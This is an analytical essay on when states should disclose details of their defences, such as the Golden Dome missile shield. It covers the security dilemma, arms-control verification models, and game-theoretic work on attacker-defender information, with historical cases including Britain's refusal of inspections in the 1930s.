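# Disclosure of defensive capabilities as a map of vulnerabilities

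## Why states are asked to reveal their defences, and why they hesitate

In December 2025 a moderator at a public defence forum asked General Michael Guetlein to describe the architecture of Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is building to protect its own territory. "I cannot," he answered. Later in the session he explained that he did not want to inform some of the people listening, according to the Reagan Foundation's transcript, *Defending the Homeland* (2025).

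His refusal is one case of a wider problem in international security. A state that builds a defence usually wants its rivals to believe it is only defensive, because rivals who expect an attack will arm themselves or strike first. Convincing them of this is called reassurance, and the most direct way to do it is to show them what the system can do. But this also shows them the system's limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls the arms-control version of this conflict the transparency-security trade-off, in which a state has to reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. The same problem arises for any defensive capability, meaning any system that stops or limits an attack, including software that patches flaws and tools that screen for dangerous material.

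### The security dilemma

The demand for disclosure grew out of a theory about why peaceful states arm against each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states seldom have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and whatever the British intended, the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain took it for a weapon of attack. Jervis agreed that the fleet was aimed at Britain, but thought the British had overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

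In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Together, these two conditions give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell defence from offence | Doubly dangerous. Europe before the First World War came close to this. | The dilemma remains, but states can find policies that leave both sides secure. Most of history fits here. |
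| States can tell defence from offence | No dilemma, though aggression is still possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. |

The bottom row shows why disclosure is attractive. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other and identify an aggressor by the weapons it buys.

Diplomats have long disagreed about how often anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga held that the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that even if the line was blurred, many cases fell clearly on one side or the other. Jervis leaned towards Simon, since a fort cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory, but he also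 collected cases in which defences made it easier to attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Even a fort, which is almost purely defensive, can free its owner to attack somewhere else. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications kept France out.

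### How a missile shield can alarm a rival

The difficulty is worse with nuclear weapons. No state can reliably stop a full nuclear attack, so each is deterred by the other's ability to retaliate after being attacked, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The resulting stability depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. Jervis concluded that under these conditions weapons that protect cities count as offensive, because a state whose population is safe can threaten others without fearing retaliation. The same logic explains why some arms controllers of the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they protect the ability to retaliate.

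Even a thin missile shield can be alarming when its owner also has the offensive force to strike first. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 30. If the country launches everything, 370 get through and the shield makes almost no difference. If the rival strikes first and destroys 360 on the ground, 40 are left, and the shield cuts those to 10.

China and Russia made this argument about Golden Dome in their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). They described a first strike followed by the use of missile defences against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike", and inferred that some nuclear states were seeking "strategic invulnerability". *Golden Dome for America*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, traces Russia's part of the complaint to older worries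 about American missile defence. In May 2026 the two governments raised the subject again and accused Washington of endangering strategic stability, as Wang reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*. *The end of nuclear arms control?*, from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, objects that the 2025 statement calls the link between offensive and defensive arms a fundamental principle but cites no international document for it. That is a fair criticism of the diplomacy, but it doesn't answer the argument that a first strike would leave fewer missiles for the defences to stop.

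If a state is alarmed by a rival's defences because it cannot see them, the natural proposal is for the rival to reveal them. A shield that can stop ten missiles poses little danger to a state with hundreds, and the shield's owner gains if it can prove that limit. The United States has made Russia offers of this sort about its missile defences. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler extends the idea to defensive weapons that advanced AI would help to build and that rivals could verify.

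### What a state could disclose

A state can disclose at least six things about a defence: that it exists, what it is for, how much of it there is, how well it performs, where it is and where its gaps are. These disclosures carry very different risks.

A state that admits it has a system spares its rival the shock of discovering it, which would look like evidence of preparation for war. A rival must also know about a system to be deterred by it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time, and *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from this plot to consider secret weapons. However, *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken) notes that concealing a system delays an adversary's response, so announcing it lets the adversary start looking for countermeasures sooner. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long) finds that states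 are more willing to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

A state can easily declare what its defences are for, but other states may find the declaration hard to believe. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for defence against missiles from peer, near-peer and rogue adversaries. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guetlein gave a narrower priority, defence against a surprise "decapitation" strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state. A Russian planner could find the narrower aim reassuring, but would also notice that a second stage, using newer technology, is due by 2035 and that one president's priorities do not bind the next. The declared purpose still gives an attacker some indication of the system's limits, because a system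 designed for small attacks probably cannot cope with large ones.

The number of weapons a state builds reveals more about its intentions than its statements do. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain reasoned that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further armaments could be for. Jervis cites this as a typical inference from excess arms, but warns that such inferences are often wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look. The number of interceptors distinguishes a missile shield against North Korea from one against Russia. Defense Daily reported that the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors between $161 billion and $831 billion, depending on how many the country needs and how large a threat they must counter. A credible limit on interceptors would therefore reassure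 Moscow a good deal, but it would also let an attacker work out how many missiles would exhaust the supply. For example, a defender with 60 interceptors who fires two at each incoming warhead would run out after 30 warheads.

Test data could show that an interceptor is too slow to catch long-range missiles and so cannot weaken anyone's nuclear retaliation. But the same data might also reveal that each interceptor hits half the time. If the defender fires two at every warhead, and their failures are independent, one warhead in four gets through, and an attacker can work out how many to send.

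Disclosing where defences are can reassure a rival by ruling out some of their possible purposes. Interceptors beside a missile field protect a state's ability to retaliate, while those around a capital protect the people who might order a first strike. But disclosure also gives an attacker targets and shows which routes avoid the defence. For missile submarines, it would destroy the stability it was meant to serve, because they guarantee a second strike only as long as nobody can find them.

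Gaps in a defence are the hardest thing for a state to disclose. A list of the attacks it cannot stop would be the most convincing proof that it is not seeking invulnerability, but it would also be the most helpful disclosure to an attacker. How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends heavily on its detail. Guetlein told the Reagan Foundation's audience that the United States lacks much capability to defend itself, and the *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, refers to a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors. A rival learns from these remarks that the existing defence is thin, but not which approach is undefended. Only the second fact would be a vulnerability in the strict sense, meaning a specific weakness that an attacker who knows of it can use.

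A state can release some of the six kinds of information and withhold others. Partial transparency means disclosing, for example, purpose, upper limits and test results while withholding locations, gaps and design. Drexler describes such an arrangement in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, in which agreed benchmarks confirm what a weapon can and cannot do without exposing how it works. Aggregate transparency means giving totals or averages without the figures for single sites or systems. Russia's 2022 declaration under the New START treaty, which Defense Daily also cites, gave a total of 1,549 deployed strategic warheads on 540 missiles and bombers without naming any base.

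Neither method is completely secure. Coe and Vaynman point out that readers can sometimes infer what a state left out of a voluntary report. If a government declares 60 interceptors at three sites, and satellite pictures show 25 at each of two sites, the third must have 10.

### Who receives the information

A state may disclose details of its defences to reassure a rival, but the rival is seldom the only one to learn them. It can pass them on to a third country, which may have more use for them. Data on an American missile defence would be worth less to Russia, which could overwhelm a thin defence by numbers alone, than to North Korea, which has few missiles and would need to get them around it. Information that the United States can safely share with Russia may therefore become dangerous once North Korea has it too.

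Criminal groups, terrorists and other non-state attackers can also learn from disclosures. They are not party to the security dilemma, so a government gets no reassurance in return for what they learn. How much they can do with the information depends on the field. A gang cannot exploit a hole in a missile shield, but anyone with a computer and the necessary skill can exploit a flaw in common software.

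States also face pressure to disclose from their own public, including the legislators who pay for the defence and the companies that build it. *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had forbidden officials to talk about the Golden Dome programme in 2025, but that by August 2026 its director, Guetlein, was publicly appealing for support. An official who wants money has to say that the present defences are weak, and rivals can read what he says. Governments try to speak to each audience separately. Senators on the committee that oversees the programme have discussed it with Guetlein in classified settings, and he has briefed hundreds of companies one at a time. But private channels leak too. Guetlein said that adversaries began hacking the defence contractors two days after his confirmation in July 2025, according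 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*.

### Three claims about disclosure

Arguments over disclosing defences draw on three claims, and people on both sides of the debate often take one or another for granted.

Officials most often argue that disclosure guides attackers. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was staying silent because its rivals intend to exploit the programme's breakthroughs. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal went further, saying that demanding public disclosure means asking the United States "to publish a playbook for defeating it". How much disclosure helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knew and whether it can act before the defender changes the system. An attacker learns very little from the published position of a radar that satellites photograph every day,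 but a software flaw that nobody else has found may let it defeat the whole system if the flaw is published before a fix exists.

Advocates of openness answer that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst. A planner who does not know a shield's limits has to prepare for one that has none, and the weapons built in preparation leave both sides worse off. China and Russia's reaction to Golden Dome gives this claim only limited support. They condemned the system when few details of its design were public, but their stated objections were to things Washington had announced, including the aim of stopping missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries" and the plan to put interceptors in orbit. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that Moscow and Beijing do not want stability as the United States defines it, in which case no amount of information would satisfy them.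 To decide between these readings, one would need to see a rival change its plans, or at least its tone, after learning something new.

The remaining claim is that showing a strong defence deters attack. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which the attacker holds back because it expects to fail rather than because it fears punishment. Guetlein told the senators that Golden Dome would make adversaries question whether an attack could ever succeed. Supporters of the programme disagree about whether this calls for openness. The Daily Signal piece holds that a predictable defence is easier to defeat, and that secrecy forces adversaries to spend more in planning around it. On that view, doubt deters adversaries, and disclosing details would only reduce that doubt.

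Deterrence by denial can also conflict with reassurance. A missile defence strong enough to persuade Russia that a nuclear attack would fail could also make Russia fear that it could not retaliate if it were attacked first. The two aims can be compatible when the state being deterred is weaker. The United States could show North Korea that its defences would stop a dozen missiles, while showing Russia that the same defences would not stop several hundred.

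## When disclosure helps the attacker and when it helps the defender

Disclosure can guide attackers, calm rivals or deter attacks, depending on what a state reveals and to whom. Political scientists, economists and computer-security researchers have built models to predict which effect will occur. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker already knows.

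### How much openness an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman model the transparency-security trade-off with two states. State B could arm itself, and state A worries that it will. In each round, A either offers to settle their dispute or acts against B, which could mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up by A. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the terms, and then whether to spend money on arming. The attempt to arm may fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and A has to offer better terms from then on.

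While B stays closed, A depends on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, which catch an attempt to arm with some probability. That probability rises if B admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports on its own forces. A may miss cheating, but it never sees cheating that isn't there. (A modest rate of false alarms would not change the main results.)

Without an agreement, B stays closed and arms, and A either responds or tolerates it. B stays closed purely to protect its position in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix. It isn't trying to hide that it is arming, because in the model A already knows that B will arm. A government may therefore turn inspectors away even when it has nothing forbidden to hide.

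Under an agreement, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with better terms. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, B keeps its side of the bargain if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here τ is the probability that A detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating. S is the two states' combined savings from avoiding an arms race or a war. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes visible or because it fails and A detects it. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

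This condition sets a minimum for τ. The minimum is higher when B could arm quickly or when the new weapons would matter a lot. A limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons change the balance far more when the other side expects none. Sometimes spies and satellites are enough to meet the minimum, so B can remain closed and the trade-off never arises. They meet it more easily for warships, which are large and don't look like anything civilian, than for cyber weapons.

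If A can't see enough on its own to accept an agreement, B has to open up. But the more A sees, the more it learns about B's forces in general, and at some point A would do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep the agreement. B can foresee this and won't open itself that far. If A needs to see more than B is willing to show, no agreement is possible.

A simplified single-round version with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose B gains 7 by cheating undetected and loses 3 if A catches it. B no longer gains from cheating once the detection probability reaches 0.7, where the expected gain (0.3 × 7) equals the expected loss (0.7 × 3). Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to A, while attacking is worth 4 plus ten times the detection probability, because inspectors who see more also learn more that is useful in a war. A is indifferent at 0.6 and prefers to attack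 above it. The minimum needed to deter B is therefore 0.7, but the maximum at which A has no reason to attack is 0.6. A compromise at 0.65 would make things worse, because B would still cheat and A would now attack.

If the inspectors use a filter, such as a sensor that registers only whether a missile is of the banned type, they detect cheating as well as before but learn fewer other secrets. Attacking is then worth only 2 plus ten times the detection probability. The maximum level of openness rises to 0.8, so any level from 0.7 to 0.8 will support an agreement. American negotiators devised a sensor of this kind for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

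Coe and Vaynman conclude that when monitoring reveals nothing of military use, an agreement is always possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. On this account, the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states fail to limit their arms, because inspectors could always look more closely. States fail to agree when closer inspection would do too much damage by revealing militarily useful information.

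How much damage inspection does depends partly on what the inspectors are looking for. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going everywhere. Turning that material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of dozens of military bases and disguise as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors checking a ban on it would have to enter all of those bases. The damage also depends on what else a state keeps secret. Inspectors at a civilian firm in a country with a free press learn little that was not already public, while the same visit in a closed country might reveal the condition of the army or dissent within it.

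In principle, a neutral monitor could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state complies. But both sides would have to trust it. A might suspect it of hiding evidence of cheating, and B might suspect that A's spies had infiltrated it.

### When the thing on show is a defence

Coe and Vaynman's model concerns limits on arms, where most of the secrets at risk are incidental. Inspectors checking a base for banned missiles also learn how well guarded it is. These are separate facts, so a filter can hide the base's security and still show whether the missiles are there. Under a limit on interceptors, a filter can't hide the number of interceptors, which a rival needs for reassurance but which also helps an attacker. It can still reduce the risk by protecting the radar's frequencies and the interceptors' positions.

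The model's maximum also depends on A valuing the agreement enough not to exploit what it has learned. A third country that obtains the information through a leak is not restrained in this way, so if B expects its data to leak, it will accept less openness than the two-state model suggests.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never improves the military position of the monitored state, reasoning that the state would already have published anything that helped it. This assumption fits defences less well. A state with a strong defence may want to show it off but find that nobody believes its claims, and foreign inspectors could then verify them. In such cases disclosure can make the defender safer, which cannot happen in the model. Whether disclosure has this effect depends on how an attacker chooses a target.

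### Two sites and one attacker

Suppose a defender has two sites, each worth 100. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 at the strong site and 0.6 at the weak one. The attacker can strike once, loses nothing by striking, and gains whatever the defender loses.

If the attacker chooses at random, it hits each site half the time and the defender's expected loss is 40, halfway between 20 and 60. If it learns which site is weak, it attacks that one and the expected loss rises to 60. If it learns only that the average breach probability is 0.4, it still has to choose at random and the loss stays at 40. This is the argument for disclosing only aggregate figures. The argument fails if the attacker can find out one site's figure for itself, because it can then calculate the other from the average, just as it could from a declared total of interceptors.

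Now suppose the defender improves the weak site to 0.1 before publishing both figures. The attacker chooses the site at 0.2, and the expected loss is 20. This is far less than 60, but only because of the repair. Had the defender made the same repair and published nothing, an attacker choosing blindly would have caused an average loss of 15. So when attacks are free, publishing even good figures increases the defender's expected loss, because it steers the attacker away from the better-protected site.

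### Spending as a signal

Even a defender who publishes nothing may reveal a weak site by repairing it. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analysed a defender who must spend before an attacker, such as a terrorist group, decides where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable its sites are, but the attacker can see where the money goes. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there but also makes that attack more likely.

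In the two-site example, strengthening the weak site can reveal which one it is. Suppose the defender's budget can lower breach probabilities by 0.1 in total, and a given sum has the same effect at either site. If the defender spends it all on the weak site, the breach probability there falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The attacker sees the construction work, infers that this is the weak site, and attacks it, for an expected loss of 50. If the defender splits the money equally, the probabilities fall to 0.15 and 0.55, the attacker learns nothing about which site is weaker, and the expected loss is 35.

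Powell found that when an extra unit of spending does no more good at a vulnerable site than elsewhere, the need for secrecy usually outweighs the need for repairs. The defender then allocates its money the same way whatever it knows about its weak points, which game theorists call pooling.

The result can reverse when vulnerable sites are easier to improve. Suppose the weakness is an unlocked gate. Spending the whole budget on it would take the weak site from 0.6 to 0.1, while an equal split would leave the sites at 0.35 and 0.15. The expected loss is now 25 if the defender splits the money and 20 if it all goes to the gate, even though the repair shows any passer-by which site was weak. Powell claims only that repair may be the better choice under these conditions. A defender with a cheap and thorough fix has much less reason to worry about what the fix reveals than one who can afford only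 a slight improvement.

### Why a defender might publish its allocation

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), an article from the same year, concluded that the defender prefers its allocation of resources to be public, which seems to support the opposite view. Bier (2005) set out the reasoning in an earlier report with the same title.

In their model too, the defender spends first and the attacker then picks one target. The attacker can see how well protected every site is and knows how much each one matters to the defender, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site. A terrorist group might prefer a famous monument to a chemical plant, and the defender can only assign probabilities to such preferences.

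An attacker who knows the defender's values and budget can work out how the defender will allocate its defences, and in equilibrium it guesses correctly even if the allocation is secret. Publishing that same allocation wouldn't change what the attacker does, so it can't hurt the defender. Publicity can help, because a defender whose choices are visible can pick a different allocation to steer the attacker. This argument holds only if the attacker could have predicted the defences without disclosure.

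Bier and colleagues find that a defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable than it has to be, even when reducing the vulnerability would be free, because the weaker site steers the attacker away from a more valuable one. Suppose a dam is worth 100 to the defender and a warehouse 20, with breach probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, and the attacker values them equally. The attacker chooses the warehouse, and the expected loss is 10. The defender should refuse a free upgrade that cuts the warehouse's breach probability to 0.1, because the attacker would switch to the dam and the expected loss would triple to 30.

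A visible defence can also shift risk to other targets. Bier suggests that when the US Postal Service made the mail more secure, it may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express. If every site has its own defender, each defender has a reason to make its site look harder to attack than its neighbours, and together they spend more than a single authority would. Allied states that advertise their defences separately could compete in the same way, and the attacker would then choose whichever ally looks weakest.

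Powell and Bier reach different answers because they make different assumptions about who has private information. In Bier's model, the attacker already knows everything about the defences and the defender is uncertain, so spending reveals nothing. In Powell's model, the defender knows where it is weak and the attacker doesn't, so every visible repair gives the attacker evidence about those weaknesses. Bier's result supports publishing a sensible allocation that an informed attacker could have predicted, but not a list of hidden weaknesses. Bier notes that a defender that has spent badly, protecting low-value sites and leaving valuable ones exposed, might well prefer to keep its allocation secret.

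Bier criticised a formula for American counter-terrorism grants that guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money regardless of risk, since Wyoming is a much less likely target than New York. Under Powell's analysis, a rule of this kind has one small merit, because terrorists learn nothing about local weaknesses by reading the budget. But that doesn't justify the formula, since terrorists can tell that New York is the more attractive target without seeing a budget.

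### What changes when attacks are costly

So far the attacker has always attacked something, so disclosure could only change where the damage fell. But most attackers have reasons to hold back, since an attack can use up scarce weapons, expose them or provoke retaliation. Suppose the attacker now loses 50 by attacking either of the two sites, and attacks only if it expects to gain more than that.

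An uninformed attacker's decision then depends on its guess. If it guesses that each site has a breach probability of 0.4, it expects to gain 40 and stays away. If it assumes poor defences and guesses 0.7, it expects to gain 70 and attacks a site at random, and the defender loses 40 on average. Publishing the true average would deter this attacker, but revealing which site is weak would not, because the attacker would then expect to gain 60 from that site.

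The table gives the defender's expected loss for attacks that are free, that cost 30 and that cost 50.

| What the attacker knows or believes | Gain it expects, before costs | Loss if attacks are free | Loss if an attack costs 30 | Loss if an attack costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it guesses 0.7 for each site | 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The average, 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Which site is weak | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
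| Both figures, after the defender has repaired the weak site | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The old average, because the defender repaired the weak site in secret | 40 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Publishing an average deters only attackers who had underestimated the defences and for whom the true figure is low enough to make an attack unprofitable. It no longer works when an attack costs 30, but repairing the weak site and publishing both figures does. Publication adds to the effect of the repair because an attacker who has heard about the repair doesn't attack, while one who hasn't still expects to gain 40 and attacks, doing 15 of damage on average.

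Bier also argues that when attacks cost the attacker very little, a small rise in the cost makes defences more valuable, because they now have a chance of deterring an attack. A further rise makes defences less valuable if attacks are already very costly, because nobody was likely to attack anyway. Governments can raise the cost through better intelligence, the threat of retaliation, or benefits that an attacker would forfeit. When there are many valuable targets, Bier thinks raising the cost is more promising than hardening them one at a time.

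The table also shows the conflict between deterrence and reassurance. The low breach probabilities that deter an attacker would also alarm a rival worried about its own ability to retaliate.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

Computer-security specialists have long said that "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) set out to explain how both could be right.

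Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the military case, it helps attackers a lot and defenders hardly at all, because a commander can order improvements without telling the world. In the open-source case, it helps attackers little, because they can already examine the program themselves, but it helps defenders a lot, because outside experts find mistakes and users learn that they need to fix them. In what Swire calls the information-sharing case, disclosure helps both sides a lot, as when a warning about a threat reaches both the people who must guard against it and the people who pose it. When disclosure helps neither side, the information is effectively already in the public domain.

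Whether disclosure helps the attacker or the defender depends heavily on how often attackers can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but it won't catch the second if the first survived to tell anyone about it. Secrecy protects a defender when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt, and they don't share what they learn. Software meets none of these conditions. A hacker can buy a copy of a popular program, attack it thousands of times at home and post the successful method online. Even in 2001, according to Swire, the American military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

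Repeated attacks also gradually reveal the secret in the two-site example. Suppose the attacker knows that the breach probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6 but not which site has which. It picks one at random and fails. Failure is twice as likely at the strong site, so the odds are now two to one that it attacked that one. If it switches to the other site, its chance of success is about 0.47, up from 0.4 on the first attempt. If it can make ten attempts, its choice of site hardly matters, because it will breach even the strong one with probability 0.89. Defending against such an attacker requires a much lower breach probability.

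By this test, missile defence is mostly like the pit, because a state can't repeatedly fire missiles at the United States to learn which ones get through. But it can watch tests and study how similar interceptors perform in other countries' wars, so its first attack would be better informed than the comparison with the pit suggests. Cyber defences are mostly the opposite, since attackers can try them repeatedly. The same is probably true of AI systems that defend computer networks, if attackers can obtain the same system and practise on it.

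The hard part is estimating how much the attacker learns each time. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that this is harder than Swire allowed, and that a defender who underestimates it will trust a secret that attackers already know. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard to make. The objection matters more for defenders who rely on secrecy, because they may not discover the error until an attack succeeds.

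Defenders can also make secrecy last longer by changing what is secret. Swire's landowner can fill in the old pits between attacks and dig new ones, so that even a perfect map of last week's pits is useless. Cryptographers apply the same idea in Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, all the mathematics is public and each user keeps one private number secret.

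*Security by Obscurity*, a response to Swire from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons to hide keys rather than methods. A user can have different keys for different times and places, so losing one does limited harm, whereas replacing a method is slow. One can also calculate how long an enemy would need to guess a key that a computer picked at random, but not how long they would need to guess a method. Armies break this principle because they often have no alternative. A troopship has to cross the ocean by some route, and the navy can only hope to keep the route secret.

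This suggests that a state deciding what to disclose about a defence should ask how quickly it could replace each secret if it got out. The state can change passwords and patrol times in hours, but it may need years to deal with a radar's blind spot. Until then, the defence depends on nobody finding out about it. A weakness like this is the most dangerous kind to publish, but secrecy is also least reliable as protection for it.

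### Revealing a capability without revealing how it works

Some military systems stop working once the enemy understands them. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities and contrast them with a tank, which still works after an opponent has read about it. They give a defensive example, the reported US attempts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. Disclosing which flaws in the missiles these methods exploit would help the attacker, because North Korea could then repair them.

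States deciding whether to reveal a secret capability weigh how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The United States kept it secret because it was valuable and irreplaceable, and the Soviet Union could have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration did reveal that it could listen to Soviet air-defence radio, which allowed it to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The administration had other ways of collecting similar intelligence, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

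Green and Long's main test case is a long Cold War contest over submarines. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet navy would make its boats quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Green and Long nevertheless conclude from the wider history that long peacetime competition can make it worthwhile to reveal a secret capability.

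A state can also show what a system does while hiding how it does it. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, recommends this for a long-range anti-ship missile. Its owner could demonstrate that it hits ships at a given distance and keep the technical data secret. Holmes adds that total secrecy can harm the defender whatever the attacker does, because crews who can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly when they need it.

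Green and Long also consider deception. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union see that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter them. This looks like a success for deterrence, but it is a poor model for reassurance, which requires a rival to believe that a system is no better than its owner claims. A rival that has caught its opponent planting false data has good reason to doubt later test results.

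### Publishing the odds and hiding the schedule

Bier's case for publicity also has an exception for air marshals. The United States keeps secret which flights carry them, and Bier accepts that this is sensible. In the model, a defender can spread protection as thinly as it likes, but a marshal can't be divided among flights. When protection comes in whole units and there are too few to cover every target, the defender does better to assign them at random.

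Researchers study this problem as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. The plan can be a set of probabilities. In the earlier example of two sites with breach probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, suppose the defender has one guard, who makes the site he is at impossible to breach. If he always stands at the weak site, the attacker goes to the strong one and the expected loss is 20. If he tosses a coin each morning to choose a site, the attacker prefers the weak site, which is unguarded half the time, and the expected loss is 30.

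The best plan is to guard the weak site three days in four. The weak site is then unguarded a quarter of the time, so an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. The strong site is unguarded three quarters of the time, which gives an attack there the same chance of success, 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The expected loss is 15 whichever site the attacker chooses. The defender can publish the breach probabilities and the three-in-four rule, and the attacker will do no better after reading them. Publication also ensures that an attacker whose costs exceed 15 knows to stay away.

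The daily schedule has to stay secret. If it leaks, the attacker always goes to the unguarded site. Three days in four it gains 20 on average, and on the fourth, when the guard is at the strong site, it gains 60, so the expected loss doubles to 30. Even an attack cost of 50 would no longer deter the attacker, since it could wait for that fourth day.

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to guards means making the method public and drawing a new secret each morning, so a leaked secret is useless the next day. Coordination becomes harder when several defenders each run their own patrols. Gan, Elkind and colleagues observe that independent defenders can waste resources when they don't coordinate, and explore pooling those resources and allocating them jointly. This fits Bier's finding that one central defender does better than many separate ones.

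The method could also reassure a rival. The published plan shows the rival that there is only one guard, and so how limited the defence is, but an attacker still doesn't know where the guard will be tomorrow. A state might do the same with mobile interceptor launchers, declaring how many it has and moving them unpredictably among prepared positions. It can't do this with interceptors in silos or a large fixed radar, because satellites can record their positions and those positions don't change.

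## Inspections refused because they would show weakness

A government that refuses inspections usually says it is protecting legitimate secrets, while its rivals usually suspect it of hiding forbidden weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may refuse even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Finding out whether a real government did so requires records of what its leaders told each other in private. Such records survive for Britain in the early 1930s and for Iraq under Saddam Hussein. They are much thinner for the American rejection of biological weapons inspections in 2001, and the motives for that decision are still disputed.

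### Britain's empty cupboard

In February 1932 some sixty countries began a conference in Geneva on limiting every kind of armament. France insisted that any agreement on armies and air forces include inspections, because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Allied officers had supervised German disarmament on German soil after the First World War. Britain and France both thought that system had worked, but under a general treaty inspectors would go to Britain as well.

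The Admiralty, which ran the navy, advised the cabinet against allowing inspections in 1932. It warned that inspectors might find out how much war material Britain held. Some stocks had sunk to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The quantities of certain materials could also reveal parts of Britain's defence plans. Through the 1920s the Treasury had held down military spending by having the services assume that there would be no major war for ten years. The cabinet abandoned that assumption in March 1932, but refilling the depots would take years, and until then Britain's safety depended partly on keeping the shortages secret.

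When a British cabinet committee discussed inspection on 19 June 1933, it worried about what France would learn, although Germany was the obvious country to hide weaknesses from. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the minutes record the fear that permanent inspection would show France that Britain's obligation was "of no use at all".

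The danger was that France would stop believing Britain's promise. France might then have armed faster or looked for other allies, and Germany could have inferred Britain's weakness from that reaction. This danger does not fit a model in which the inspecting state exploits what it learns, because France was not going to attack Britain. Secrecy kept the guarantee useful as a deterrent, but it also left France planning around help that Britain could not give, and the French general staff might have planned better with the true figures.

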